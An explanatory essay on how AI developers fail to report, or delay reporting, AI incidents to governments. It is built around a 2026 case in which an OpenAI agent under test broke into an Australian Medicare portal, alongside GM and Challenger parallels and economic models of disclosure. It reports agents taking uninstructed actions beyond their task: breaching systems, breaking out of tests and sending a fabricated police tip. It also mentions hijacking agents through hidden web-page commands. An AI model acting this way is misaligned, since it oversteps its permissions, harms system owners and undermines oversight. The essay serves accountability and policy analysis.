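# Concealment of AI incidents by developers from their own governments

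## The reporting chain and the ways it breaks

A company conceals an AI incident when it knows that one of its AI systems has caused harm, or a serious risk of harm, and knowingly keeps this from an authority. Governments care because they can rarely see such incidents themselves. The models run on the company's machines and most of the evidence is in its logs, so officials usually learn of an incident only if the company tells them. Regulators of chemicals, aircraft and personal data have depended on companies in the same way for decades. However, in much of what people call concealment, the company either never noticed the incident or was slow to report it.

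On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into the non-public side of an Australian government statistics portal. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. OpenAI was training and testing the model internally and had set it a question about public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figures, found a way past the public pages and kept looking from inside the service. OpenAI's security staff had written up the event by 12 August, and the company told the Australian government by email on 10 September.

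The breach did little damage. The portal held aggregate figures about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the information "not particularly sensitive". Unusually, the dates are public. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day.

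### What counts as an incident

OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or the theft or misuse of one, causes harm or a serious risk of harm. That is a wide net, and the US standards agency casts one about as wide: NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for these systems.)

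The Medicare case belongs to a narrower class, the control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the fullest official definition. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

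The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in the Medicare case. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission causes a control incident without any break-in, and a company whose procedures cover only break-ins could easily classify it as an engineering problem.

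The co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the definition's exclusion of hijacked agents a blind spot. His company sells security, but the objection is reasonable because the owner of the damaged system suffers the same harm whether or not an outsider directed the agent. The broader term "AI incident" covers both cases.

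A near miss is an event that did no harm but created a foreseeable risk of it. NIST, NSA and CISA instead use the term for an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under their definition, an agent that breaks out already counts as an incident, even if it hurts nobody. Under either definition, near misses are the events outsiders are least likely to hear about, because there is no victim to complain.

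NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for a formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company can therefore share a lot of information through blog posts and conference talks without having reported any incidents.

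### Five steps from the event to another state

Before a government abroad can act on a warning that starts with a frontier developer, five things have to happen in order:

1. The event takes place.
2. Someone in the company notices it.
3. The news reaches people who can decide what to do about it. This upward passage of bad news is called escalation.
4. The company tells an authority.
5. The authority tells other agencies at home and other governments abroad, which is onward sharing.

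The most common early failure is that nobody notices the incident. Traces of the Medicare break-in were among what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI reviewed them only because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American AI platform, in July. Australia's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first. CNA reported in November 2026 that AI firms had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

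An incident may go unreported if the person who notices it has no power to report it. An engineer may see a strange log entry, patch the test environment and move on without telling the lawyers who know what the company must report. In the Medicare case, according to the tabled documents, OpenAI's security team knew by 12 August. When the chief executive found out is a separate and important question.

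Once a developer's leaders learn of an incident, they can withhold the news, delay it, or send it somewhere it is unlikely to be read promptly. OpenAI, for example, wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff check it once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone opened the message.

The remaining failures lie with governments. An authority may protect the company by withholding or softening the report because the government treats the company's success as a national interest. Confidentiality terms in the law or agreement under which the company submitted the report may also forbid the authority to pass it on. An authority can also be slow to pass a report on. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, five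 days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office heard after nine days.

The AI Safety Institute, the Australian body that covers this subject, did too, and only after a ministerial staffer raised it because "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. An affected government may have its own reasons to keep an incident quiet, at least for a while.

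### Detection lag and notification lag

Two intervals measure how long the company's part of the chain took. Detection lag is the time from the event to its discovery by the company. Notification lag is the time from discovery to telling an authority. The Medicare dates, all in Australian time, give both:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
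| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the event | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate learns of it | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

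The detection lag was therefore at most 54 days and the notification lag at least 29, because the team may have found the event somewhat before it wrote it up. (Press accounts usually give a total of 84 days, which comes from counting an American start date against an Australian end date.)

Adding the detection lag and the notification lag together hides what went wrong, because they have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag. OpenAI said in September that its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged a team for urgent review. If that is right, the 54-day detection lag would shrink to almost nothing, but the 29-day notification lag could remain unchanged. Shortening the notification lag requires a rule or a decision by management.

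A developer can also promptly report everything it knows about incidents and still know very little. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, said his company would have told the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). That promise covers only the time between detecting a breach and reporting it. The Mitiga executive's article in TechRadar cites Anthropic's own admission that a fabricated tip, which one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July, went undetected for 72 days.

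The lags are harder to separate than the table suggests. "Discovery" could mean when an automated monitor raises a flag, when an analyst reads it, or when an investigation ends weeks later. Lawmakers have to choose one of these as the reporting trigger, the fact or finding that starts the legal duty to report, and a company that prefers a late interpretation gains time without breaking any rule it knows of. Starting the deadline at discovery also creates a worse incentive, because a company that searches less for incidents will have fewer to report.

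### Not noticing, being slow and choosing silence

Non-detection, delay and concealment look the same from outside the company. An official in Canberra in late August 2026 would have heard nothing whether OpenAI was unaware of the break-in, still writing it up, or determined to hide it. An investigator needs evidence from inside the company to tell the three apart.

Dated internal records are the main evidence of where the reporting chain broke. A ticket, alert or chat message shows the latest date by which someone knew about the event. If OpenAI's first record of the Medicare break-in dates from August, the company was silent before then because it had not detected the break-in. A monitor alert from June that somebody had closed without reading would point to a failure of escalation, and one that somebody had read and understood would point to something worse. The company may still be at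 fault for not detecting an incident, since it decides how much monitoring to run.

Concealment requires a person who understood that the event mattered to an authority, could have informed that authority or had someone else do so, and chose not to. A junior analyst who reads a note about the event and assumes that senior staff are handling it has not concealed anything, but an executive who reads the same note and orders everyone to wait until after a product launch to report it probably has.

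What the company told officials in the meantime is often the most revealing evidence, because any contact with the government is a chance to disclose the incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and that Altman did not mention the breach. If Altman knew about it by then, he appears to have withheld it; otherwise, the news had not reached him from lower in the company.

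The email of 10 September raises a similar problem. OpenAI wrote that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". The later statement reproduced by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review may have discovered this after the email was sent. Only the review's dated working papers could show whether anyone already knew about the credentials when the email went out.

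In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company said it delayed because it had meant to send agencies a detailed account once the investigation was complete. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Sydney hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The explanation is self-serving, but it fits the main fact in OpenAI's favour, that it volunteered a breach Australia had failed to spot. On this evidence, the breach went undetected for up to eight weeks, and OpenAI then delayed reporting it for at least four more. Calling this concealment would require proof that someone at OpenAI decided to keep Australia from knowing, and the meeting with Marles is suggestive at most.

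### Home and affected governments

The Medicare break-in concerned two governments. The home government is the government of the country where the developer is based, here the United States. The affected government is the government of a country whose people or systems the incident touched, here Australia. Sometimes one government is both, since the TechRadar article's list of outside parties also includes US State Department forms.

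When the developer's home government and the affected government are different, they may well learn of an incident at different times. The home government can pass laws that bind the developer directly and usually has officials who talk to it every week. The affected government has less legal power over a foreign company, but it may own the server that the agent entered, so it could in principle notice first. The developer may also know that an agent has misbehaved well before it works out whose systems the agent reached. If the developer reports only to the home government, the affected government depends on the home government to pass the report along.

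American guidance reflects this difference. The National Law Review summarises the voluntary reporting practices that the three agencies recommend. They advise developers to meet their existing legal duties to report, including to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and to law enforcement, and then to share details with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These bodies are all American, and a foreign agency is treated as an affected party, like a hacked company. In its email, OpenAI treated Australia in much the same way, as the owner of a faulty website who should be told about the fault. The domestic reporting channel is also unfinished. Members of President Trump's AI task force were still discussing national standards for developers to report safety incidents when CNA reported on the task force in November 2026.

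This limits what a treaty can do. Suppose the United States had promised to warn Australia within 24 hours of learning that an American AI system had entered an Australian government network. The promise would have bound the US government but not OpenAI, and the 24 hours would have begun only when an American official found out. Until then, the United States could have complied while Australia learned nothing. A treaty could also require each state to make its developers report incidents. That would help, but the warning would still depend on the strength of domestic law and the company's willingness to obey it.

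## How a dangerous event gets lost inside a company

The first person to notice a problem seldom has the authority to report it outside the company. At an AI company, that person might be a junior engineer reading logs or an analyst responding to an automated alert. Someone on duty then triages the problem, deciding whether it needs attention now, later or never, and rates its severity. If the rating is high, lawyers work out whether the company has a duty to report. The news then goes to executives, perhaps to the board, and finally to the regulator.

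Small losses at each step add up. Suppose a report has to go through six people in turn, and each passes on nine out of ten serious reports. Only about 53% of serious reports would reach the regulator (0.9 to the sixth power). These figures are invented, and in practice the failures depend on each other, because a mild summary at the start makes every later reader less worried.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

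Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, short for "minimizing unpleasant messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser in which participants overheard that a man should phone home at once, either for very good news or for very bad news. When the man walked in, nine participants gave him the full message straight away if the news was good, but only two did if it was bad. Participants with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was. The corporate equivalent would be an email that mentions "an issue in the test environment" but doesn't say there was a break-in.

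Researchers still dispute why people hesitate to deliver bad news. In 1986 Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give someone a test result. Participants took longer to deliver bad results than good ones only when they believed the test-taker could see them, which suggests that they were protecting their image. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 participants, whose results fit better with a private fear of distressing the recipient. The difference matters when a company designs a reporting system, because an anonymous hotline protects the reporter's image but doesn't make employees less reluctant to upset their boss.

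Lester had no power over the participants, whereas a manager can damage a career. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees, all part-time MBA students, about what they had not told their bosses. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) they report that 34 of the 40 had at least once felt unable to raise something they thought important. The interviewees gave these fears as reasons, many naming more than one:

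| What they feared | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% |
| That speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm to somebody else | 20% |

The sample is small, and the interviewees mostly talked about incompetent colleagues, bad processes and pay. Physical danger was not one of the eight main categories of topic, so the study can't be used to estimate how often people keep quiet about a hazard. Its most useful finding for incident reporting is that 26 of the 34 said colleagues also knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it, so a whole team can know about a problem without the managers above it knowing.

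The fear of blame has some basis. Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard ran 11 experiments and found that people think poorly of those who bring bad news, even when the messengers obviously had no control over it, according to the British Psychological Society. Unclear roles can also affect what employees report. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility in 1986 and found more distortion in messages to superiors where employees were unsure what their job required, according to The Decision Lab.

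People can also report a danger to their superiors and still collectively misjudge it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that this happened with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster joint failed, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan showed how they and their managers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, until damage that should have alarmed them seemed routine. She called this the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan argued that nobody knowingly broke the rules, because the rules had come to permit the risk.

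The physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the accident, heard from engineers that the chance of an engine failure was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while NASA's leadership put it at 1 in 100,000. The Decision Lab suggests that each layer of staff made the estimate more optimistic for the layer above. Managers could equally have seen the engineers' figures and not believed them, in which case encouraging people to speak up would do less to help.

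### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took 11 years to recall cars with an ignition switch that could turn itself off. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why, and his team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. Valukas was not wholly independent, because he chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM (Insurance Journal, *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch*, 2014).

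In 2004 a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a GM test track because the driver's knee had grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* recounts that the same thing happened to Joseph Taylor, a quality manager, in a moving car, and that he did not think of it as a safety problem either.

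GM staff made the decisive mistake when they classified the stalls as a "customer satisfaction" issue. The engineers investigating the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to the accessory position, which cut the power steering and power brakes, also stopped the airbags from deploying. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said that committees spent their time debating whether a fix was cost-effective because of this classification. Cost would have been a much weaker argument if staff had classified the stalls as a "safety defect".

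In February 2005, GM told its dealers, but not its customers, that drivers could switch the engine off by accident. The notice advised dealers to have customers take unnecessary items off their key chains, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). By March, engineers were ready to propose fixes to two committees. Their presentation to one of them listed two "best solutions", neither of which improved the ignition switch itself, and no action followed.

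The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes two terms GM employees used for how such meetings went. In the "GM nod", everyone agrees to a plan, then leaves the room and does nothing. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point at others. Valukas could not work out who had decided anything. "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility," he wrote, as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

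In 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the weak switch, approved a stronger one without changing the part number. Cars from the 2008 model year onwards had far fewer of these accidents, and GM's investigators could not see why, because the part number was the same. One of them asked DeGiorgio in 2009 whether the switch had changed, and he said no. Fortune (2014) estimates that the unchanged part number delayed the investigation by seven years. DeGiorgio told Valukas that he did not remember making the change.

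Bloomberg reports that Steven Oakley, a safety inspector, told Valukas's team he had been too afraid to insist on his concerns about the Cobalt after seeing his predecessor pushed out.

GM's lawyers began to see accidents and claims relating to the switch in early 2006, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. They had many examples of crashes in which the airbags had failed, which the engineers lacked. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that a jury might award punitive damages because the company had gone so long without addressing the problem. Yet Valukas found that the in-house lawyers missed patterns, tolerated delays and failed to take the matter to their superiors. A lawyer who settles claims one at a time can handle each competently without ever asking what is wrong with the car. World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet that drew on press summaries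 of the report, says that junior lawyers approved a $5 million settlement and that the general counsel did not learn of the defect until January 2014.

Some employees also took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want them to, though investigators found no order to that effect. Notes do carry a legal risk, since people suing a company can demand its documents. But without notes, the next engineer on the case has to start over, and an outside investigator lacks the dated records that could show whether the company hid the problem or did not know about it.

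In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done in years of investigation. GM then took another ten months to order a recall. Its top executives first heard of the defect in December 2013, according to MPR News. On 7 February 2014 GM notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of a defect in 619,122 cars. The law had required it to do so within five working days. In a 2014 consent order with NHTSA, GM agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations.

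GM later recalled about 2.6 million cars over this switch and forced out 15 employees. It initially acknowledged at least 13 deaths. According to an online encyclopedia entry on the recalls, GM paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the US government, and further recalls brought the worldwide total to nearly 30 million cars.

The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* notes that GM had reported 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled cars to the regulator, NHTSA, through 2013. NHTSA missed several chances to find the defect in the information it had, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). A company can apparently send a regulator thousands of reports without alerting it to a danger, because someone has to connect the reports to see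 it.

### The same filters at OpenAI

Carmakers hear from crash victims, but an AI company may receive no complaint and have only its logs to work from. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was using around 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to have its models search some 50 petabytes of data for agents that had misbehaved. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic similarly searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and said it had found no breaches of Australian government sites.

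OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, partly because it wanted more facts first. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, also testified in Sydney on 6 October that nobody had rung a minister because "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

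This resembles what happened to GM's stalls. People who find a security flaw in someone else's website usually tell the technical staff who can fix it, and OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" in the portal. Once staff had classified the event that way, a message to a security inbox was the normal next step, and a call to a minister would have looked strange. But the vulnerability mattered less to Australia than the fact that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system by itself.

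The mild description then reached the responsible Australian minister. According to Information Age, a ministerial briefing on 18 September called the incident "low impact" and closely followed OpenAI's assurance that there was no evidence of access to patient records or credentials. That day, Services Australia's security team was still going through the logs to check the company's account.

Kwon's reported answers do not show who decided to wait, who above the security team knew, or whether anyone had told Sam Altman before his September meeting with Marles, the deputy prime minister. If nobody had, the "technical" label may be the reason, since a security team treating the matter as a website flaw would not think to brief the chief executive. It would still be a bad failure of escalation, because preparing a chief executive to meet a deputy prime minister ought to include asking what trouble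 the company has in that country.

OpenAI says it will now notify affected parties before it fully understands an event. Kwon told the hearing that the company's newer monitoring had let it warn the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but it is only one case, and OpenAI handled it under national scrutiny.

Boards can miss things as well. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors until 2023, has described a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint board's approval. When the New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had used an early version of GPT-4. The denial may well have been sincere, because the spokesman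 may not have been told. No harm from the test has come to light, so it was a lapse in the company's procedures and probably not an AI incident. It is still troubling, because a safety board can't reliably give early warnings if staff can bypass it unnoticed.

### Leaders who did not know

Concealment means knowingly withholding information, so an executive who never heard of an incident did not conceal it. Valukas took this view of GM. In news footage that Lesson Planet transcribes, he says he found nobody with evidence "which they considered to be safety information which they deliberately withheld". Dozens of people at GM knew that the cars stalled, but the word "considered" excludes them because they had not classified the stalls as a safety problem.

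Critics found that too generous. The Center for Auto Safety pointed out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls and that GM had fought and lost a court case over whether stalling is a safety defect, so the company, at least, had reason to know that it is. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, writing in Time (2014), called the affair an "institutional cover-up". Representative Diana DeGette accepted that senior executives may not have known, but said that this "does not absolve them of responsibility" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). Mary Barra, the chief executive, had run product development from 2011, and the vehicle safety staff had reported to her directly or through others.

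DeGette has the better of this. "Cover-up" suggests a decision that nobody has shown GM's leaders made, and using the word for every failure leaves none for the company that does decide to lie. But leaders choose who reports to whom, what counts as serious and what happens to people who raise problems, and they can answer for those choices without having known about a particular defect. (Leaders who arrange not to know are a different and worse case.)

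The 2009 denial by DeGiorgio, the GM engineer, is the hardest part of the case to classify. If he remembered the change, he lied to a colleague, and that lie helped keep the regulator ignorant for years even though nobody had lied to the regulator. A law that punishes only false statements to the government would not cover that lie.

For the same reason, a duty to report should fall on the company and not depend on what its chief executive knew. If the reporting period starts when any employee responsible for security understands what has happened, OpenAI's started by 12 August, regardless of what Altman had heard when he met Marles.

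## When a company gains by staying silent

Once a company's leaders learn of an incident, they can consider whether reporting it would hurt the company more than hiding it. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly among polluters and firms that sell shares. A legal duty to report doesn't remove the choice. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms under such a duty still weigh the penalty for breaking it against what they would lose by obeying.

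A small model of the decision needs four quantities:

- D is what the company loses by disclosing the incident.
- p is the chance that the incident comes out anyway.
- H is what the company loses if it does come out, before any punishment for hiding it.
- S is the extra sanction for having hidden it.

Silence costs the company p × (H + S) on average. A company that cares only about money therefore reports when D < p × (H + S).

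Suppose D is $50 million and H is $80 million. (All figures in these examples are illustrative.) H is larger because a company that discloses an incident itself can choose the timing and give its own explanation. If p is 30%, silence costs $24 million on average, which is $26 million less than reporting. The company would then need to face a sanction above about $87 million before reporting became the less expensive choice. If p is 70%, silence costs $56 million on average, so the company would report even without the threat of a sanction.

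| Chance the incident comes out (p) | Average cost of silence with no sanction | Sanction needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 million | Above $420 million |
| 30% | $24 million | Above $87 million |
| 50% | $40 million | Above $20 million |
| 60% | $48 million | Above $3.3 million |
| 70% | $56 million | None |

US state AI laws set fines of $1 million to $3 million. At p = 30%, a $3 million fine adds $0.9 million to the average cost of silence, which is far too little to change this company's decision. The fine would change it only if p were between about 60.2% and 62.5% and the law covered the incident. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that nearly every incident it discusses appears to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves individual cases to a separate legal analysis. Other parts of S, such as the cost of a fraud prosecution, could be much larger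 than the fines.

Raising the probability of discovery, p, from 30% to 40% adds $8 million to the expected cost of silence, as much as a new sanction of about $27 million would if p stayed at 30%.

### What a frontier developer stands to lose

Lawsuits are an obvious part of D. A candid incident report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), there is evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and AI companies are unlikely to be an exception.

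Customers may also cancel contracts, and a company about to sell shares has a valuation to protect. If investors value a developer at $500 billion, a fall of 0.1% is a loss of $500 million, ten times the D in the example. H would presumably grow too, but with both in the hundreds of millions of dollars, a $3 million fine would hardly affect the company's decision.

Officials who learn of a serious incident may press for a pause in training, during which rivals who kept quiet about their own incidents could catch up. Disclosure may also commit the company to searching for similar events. OpenAI's search of its logs was costing more than $15 million a month.

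A company that reports an incident bears most of the disadvantages of reporting, while everyone else can learn from the incident without them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made this point before any of the current incidents. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) called it a classic collective action problem, made worse when a developer can't trust its competitors to share their incidents too.

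The chance of exposure, p, depends largely on who else holds evidence. Victims may find traces in their own logs, although Australia's systems had missed the Medicare intrusion. Outside researchers can sometimes find more. According to *Deviant Machines*, a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity by the agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. A developer that had assumed nobody would look that far back would have had to revise its estimate of p.

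An incident is more likely to leak as more employees learn of it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance of exposure is about 40% with 50 people and about 70% with 120. In reality, people on the same team influence each other, so leaks are probably more clustered than this calculation assumes. Near misses often involve only a few engineers, so a company that reasons this way will seldom report one unless D is close to zero.

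### The value of waiting

A company can also delay its report, which often costs less than reporting immediately or never. When p is 70%, the company does intend to report. But if that is the chance of exposure over two years, the chance in any one month is only about 5%. Waiting another month therefore costs, on average, 5% of the difference between H and D, or $1.5 million. Closing a funding round or finishing a training run before reporting could easily be worth more.

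Waiting also keeps a choice open, since the company can still disclose next month but can't take back a disclosure. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a month's investigation will show the event was harmless and needs no report. Reporting now costs $50 million, because outsiders assume the worst. If the company waits, there is a 5% chance that the event becomes public during the month and the company pays $80 million. Otherwise it finishes the investigation and has a 60% chance of having to pay $50 million. Waiting therefore costs $32.5 million on average.

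The need to investigate is a good reason for a short delay, as a hasty report may well be wrong. But a company that already knows enough to report can use the same investigation as an excuse to wait. Its leaders can ask for one more review, then an outside opinion, and each request will look responsible. OpenAI's wish to give Australia a complete account could have been a good reason for delay or an excuse of this kind.

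Investors may also reward delay. In the model of *Not Only What But also When*, they interpret later disclosures more favourably. The same model predicts that managers will disclose earlier if they care more about the short-term share price, for example when they are about to issue shares. Anthropic disclosed several incidents in October 2026, the month it filed for a US share offering. This fits the prediction, but it is one case, and it could also be explained by lawyers, who warn companies selling shares about leaving information out.

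### Paying companies to own up

Governments can reduce D instead of increasing S. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how large a discount a wrongdoer should get for coming forward. Someone who reports a harmful act receives a sanction r with certainty, while someone who stays silent is inspected with probability p and receives a sanction s if caught. Reporting is worthwhile only if r is no more than p × s.

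If a company faces a $100 million fine for an unreported harmful act and a 30% chance of inspection, it will report the act when the fine for doing so is $30 million or less. At exactly $30 million, the law deters the act as well as it would without the reduced fine, because committing it costs $30 million on average either way. The authority saves money because it doesn't need to inspect companies that have already reported. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one.

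The discount in this example is large, at 70%, because the chance of getting caught is low. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small given that chance. They also argued that a suspect who confesses while the police have little evidence should get a larger reduction than one who waits until the case is nearly complete. By this reasoning, a developer that reports an incident before anyone suspects it deserves much better treatment than one that reports after a researcher has published the logs.

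In AI incidents, the government controls only part of D. Suppose $20 million of the $50 million consists of legal penalties and damages, and the other $30 million is lost business. Removing the legal part lowers D to $30 million, which is still above the $24 million cost of silence at p = 30%. However, the sanction needed to make silence as expensive as reporting falls from $87 million to $20 million. At these odds, taking a dollar off D has the same effect as adding $3.33 to S, because a company that reports pays D for certain, while one that stays silent pays S only if somebody finds out. This is the case for liability relief, a promise that a report will not be used, or not fully used, to punish the reporter. The US relief of November 2026 is one version.

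If relief is so generous that r falls well below p × s, companies expect a smaller penalty for causing harm and have less reason to be careful. Kaplow and Shavell argue for self-reporting mainly because it saves on enforcement, and they mention only in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help to limit the damage. For a government that needs to warn others about a dangerous AI system, early news matters more than savings on enforcement, so it might reasonably accept somewhat weaker deterrence in return for hearing sooner.

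Some companies would stay silent even under a well-designed scheme. Kaplow and Shavell note that people may underestimate the chance or size of the sanction, may know that their own violation is unlikely to be detected, or may not realise what they have done, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI company that files an agent's breakout under "website flaw" is in much the same position as that firm.

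### Why silence does not give a company away

In the model so far, silence is neutral, but a sensible outsider might take it as a bad sign. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples, who may be vague but may not lie. If the label gives no number, a buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". Knowing this, the seller states the true number.

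Suppose five AI developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year, and everyone knows that each developer has counted its own. The developer with none announces it. Customers then assume that the other four average 2.5, so the developer with one incident does better by disclosing it. The developers with two and three then disclose for the same reason. Only the developer with four stays silent, and customers can infer its total. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman and gave a regulated firm as another example of an interested party. He described the listener's best attitude as "extreme skepticism" towards anything withheld.

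This would make a reporting law unnecessary if it worked for AI incidents, but it depends on several conditions. Disclosure has to cost nothing, whereas D in the example is $50 million. Outsiders have to be able to check a company's statements, and they can seldom check a developer's logs. It also helps if the company knows what its audience wants, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains. An agent that breaks out of its test may alarm a regulator and impress an investor, so a company may keep quiet even if its record isn't the worst.

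The most important condition here is that outsiders know the company has something to disclose. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumed that the listener could detect withholding, and left the case where the listener can't for later work. Dye (1985) addressed that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* by allowing for a chance that the manager has no information. Some firms are then silent because they have no information, and firms with bad news can hide among them.

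A numerical example shows how much bad news this lets companies withhold. Suppose a company's news about its own systems can fall anywhere from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent), with every value equally likely, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance the company has any news. They can't rate a silent company at 0, because many silent companies have no news and would be rated 50 on average. Companies therefore disclose news above about 41 and withhold anything worse, and outsiders rate every silent company at about 41. If outsiders are 90% sure that the company has news, the cut-off drops to about 24. At 99% it is about 9, and at complete certainty it reaches 0, so companies disclose all their news, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

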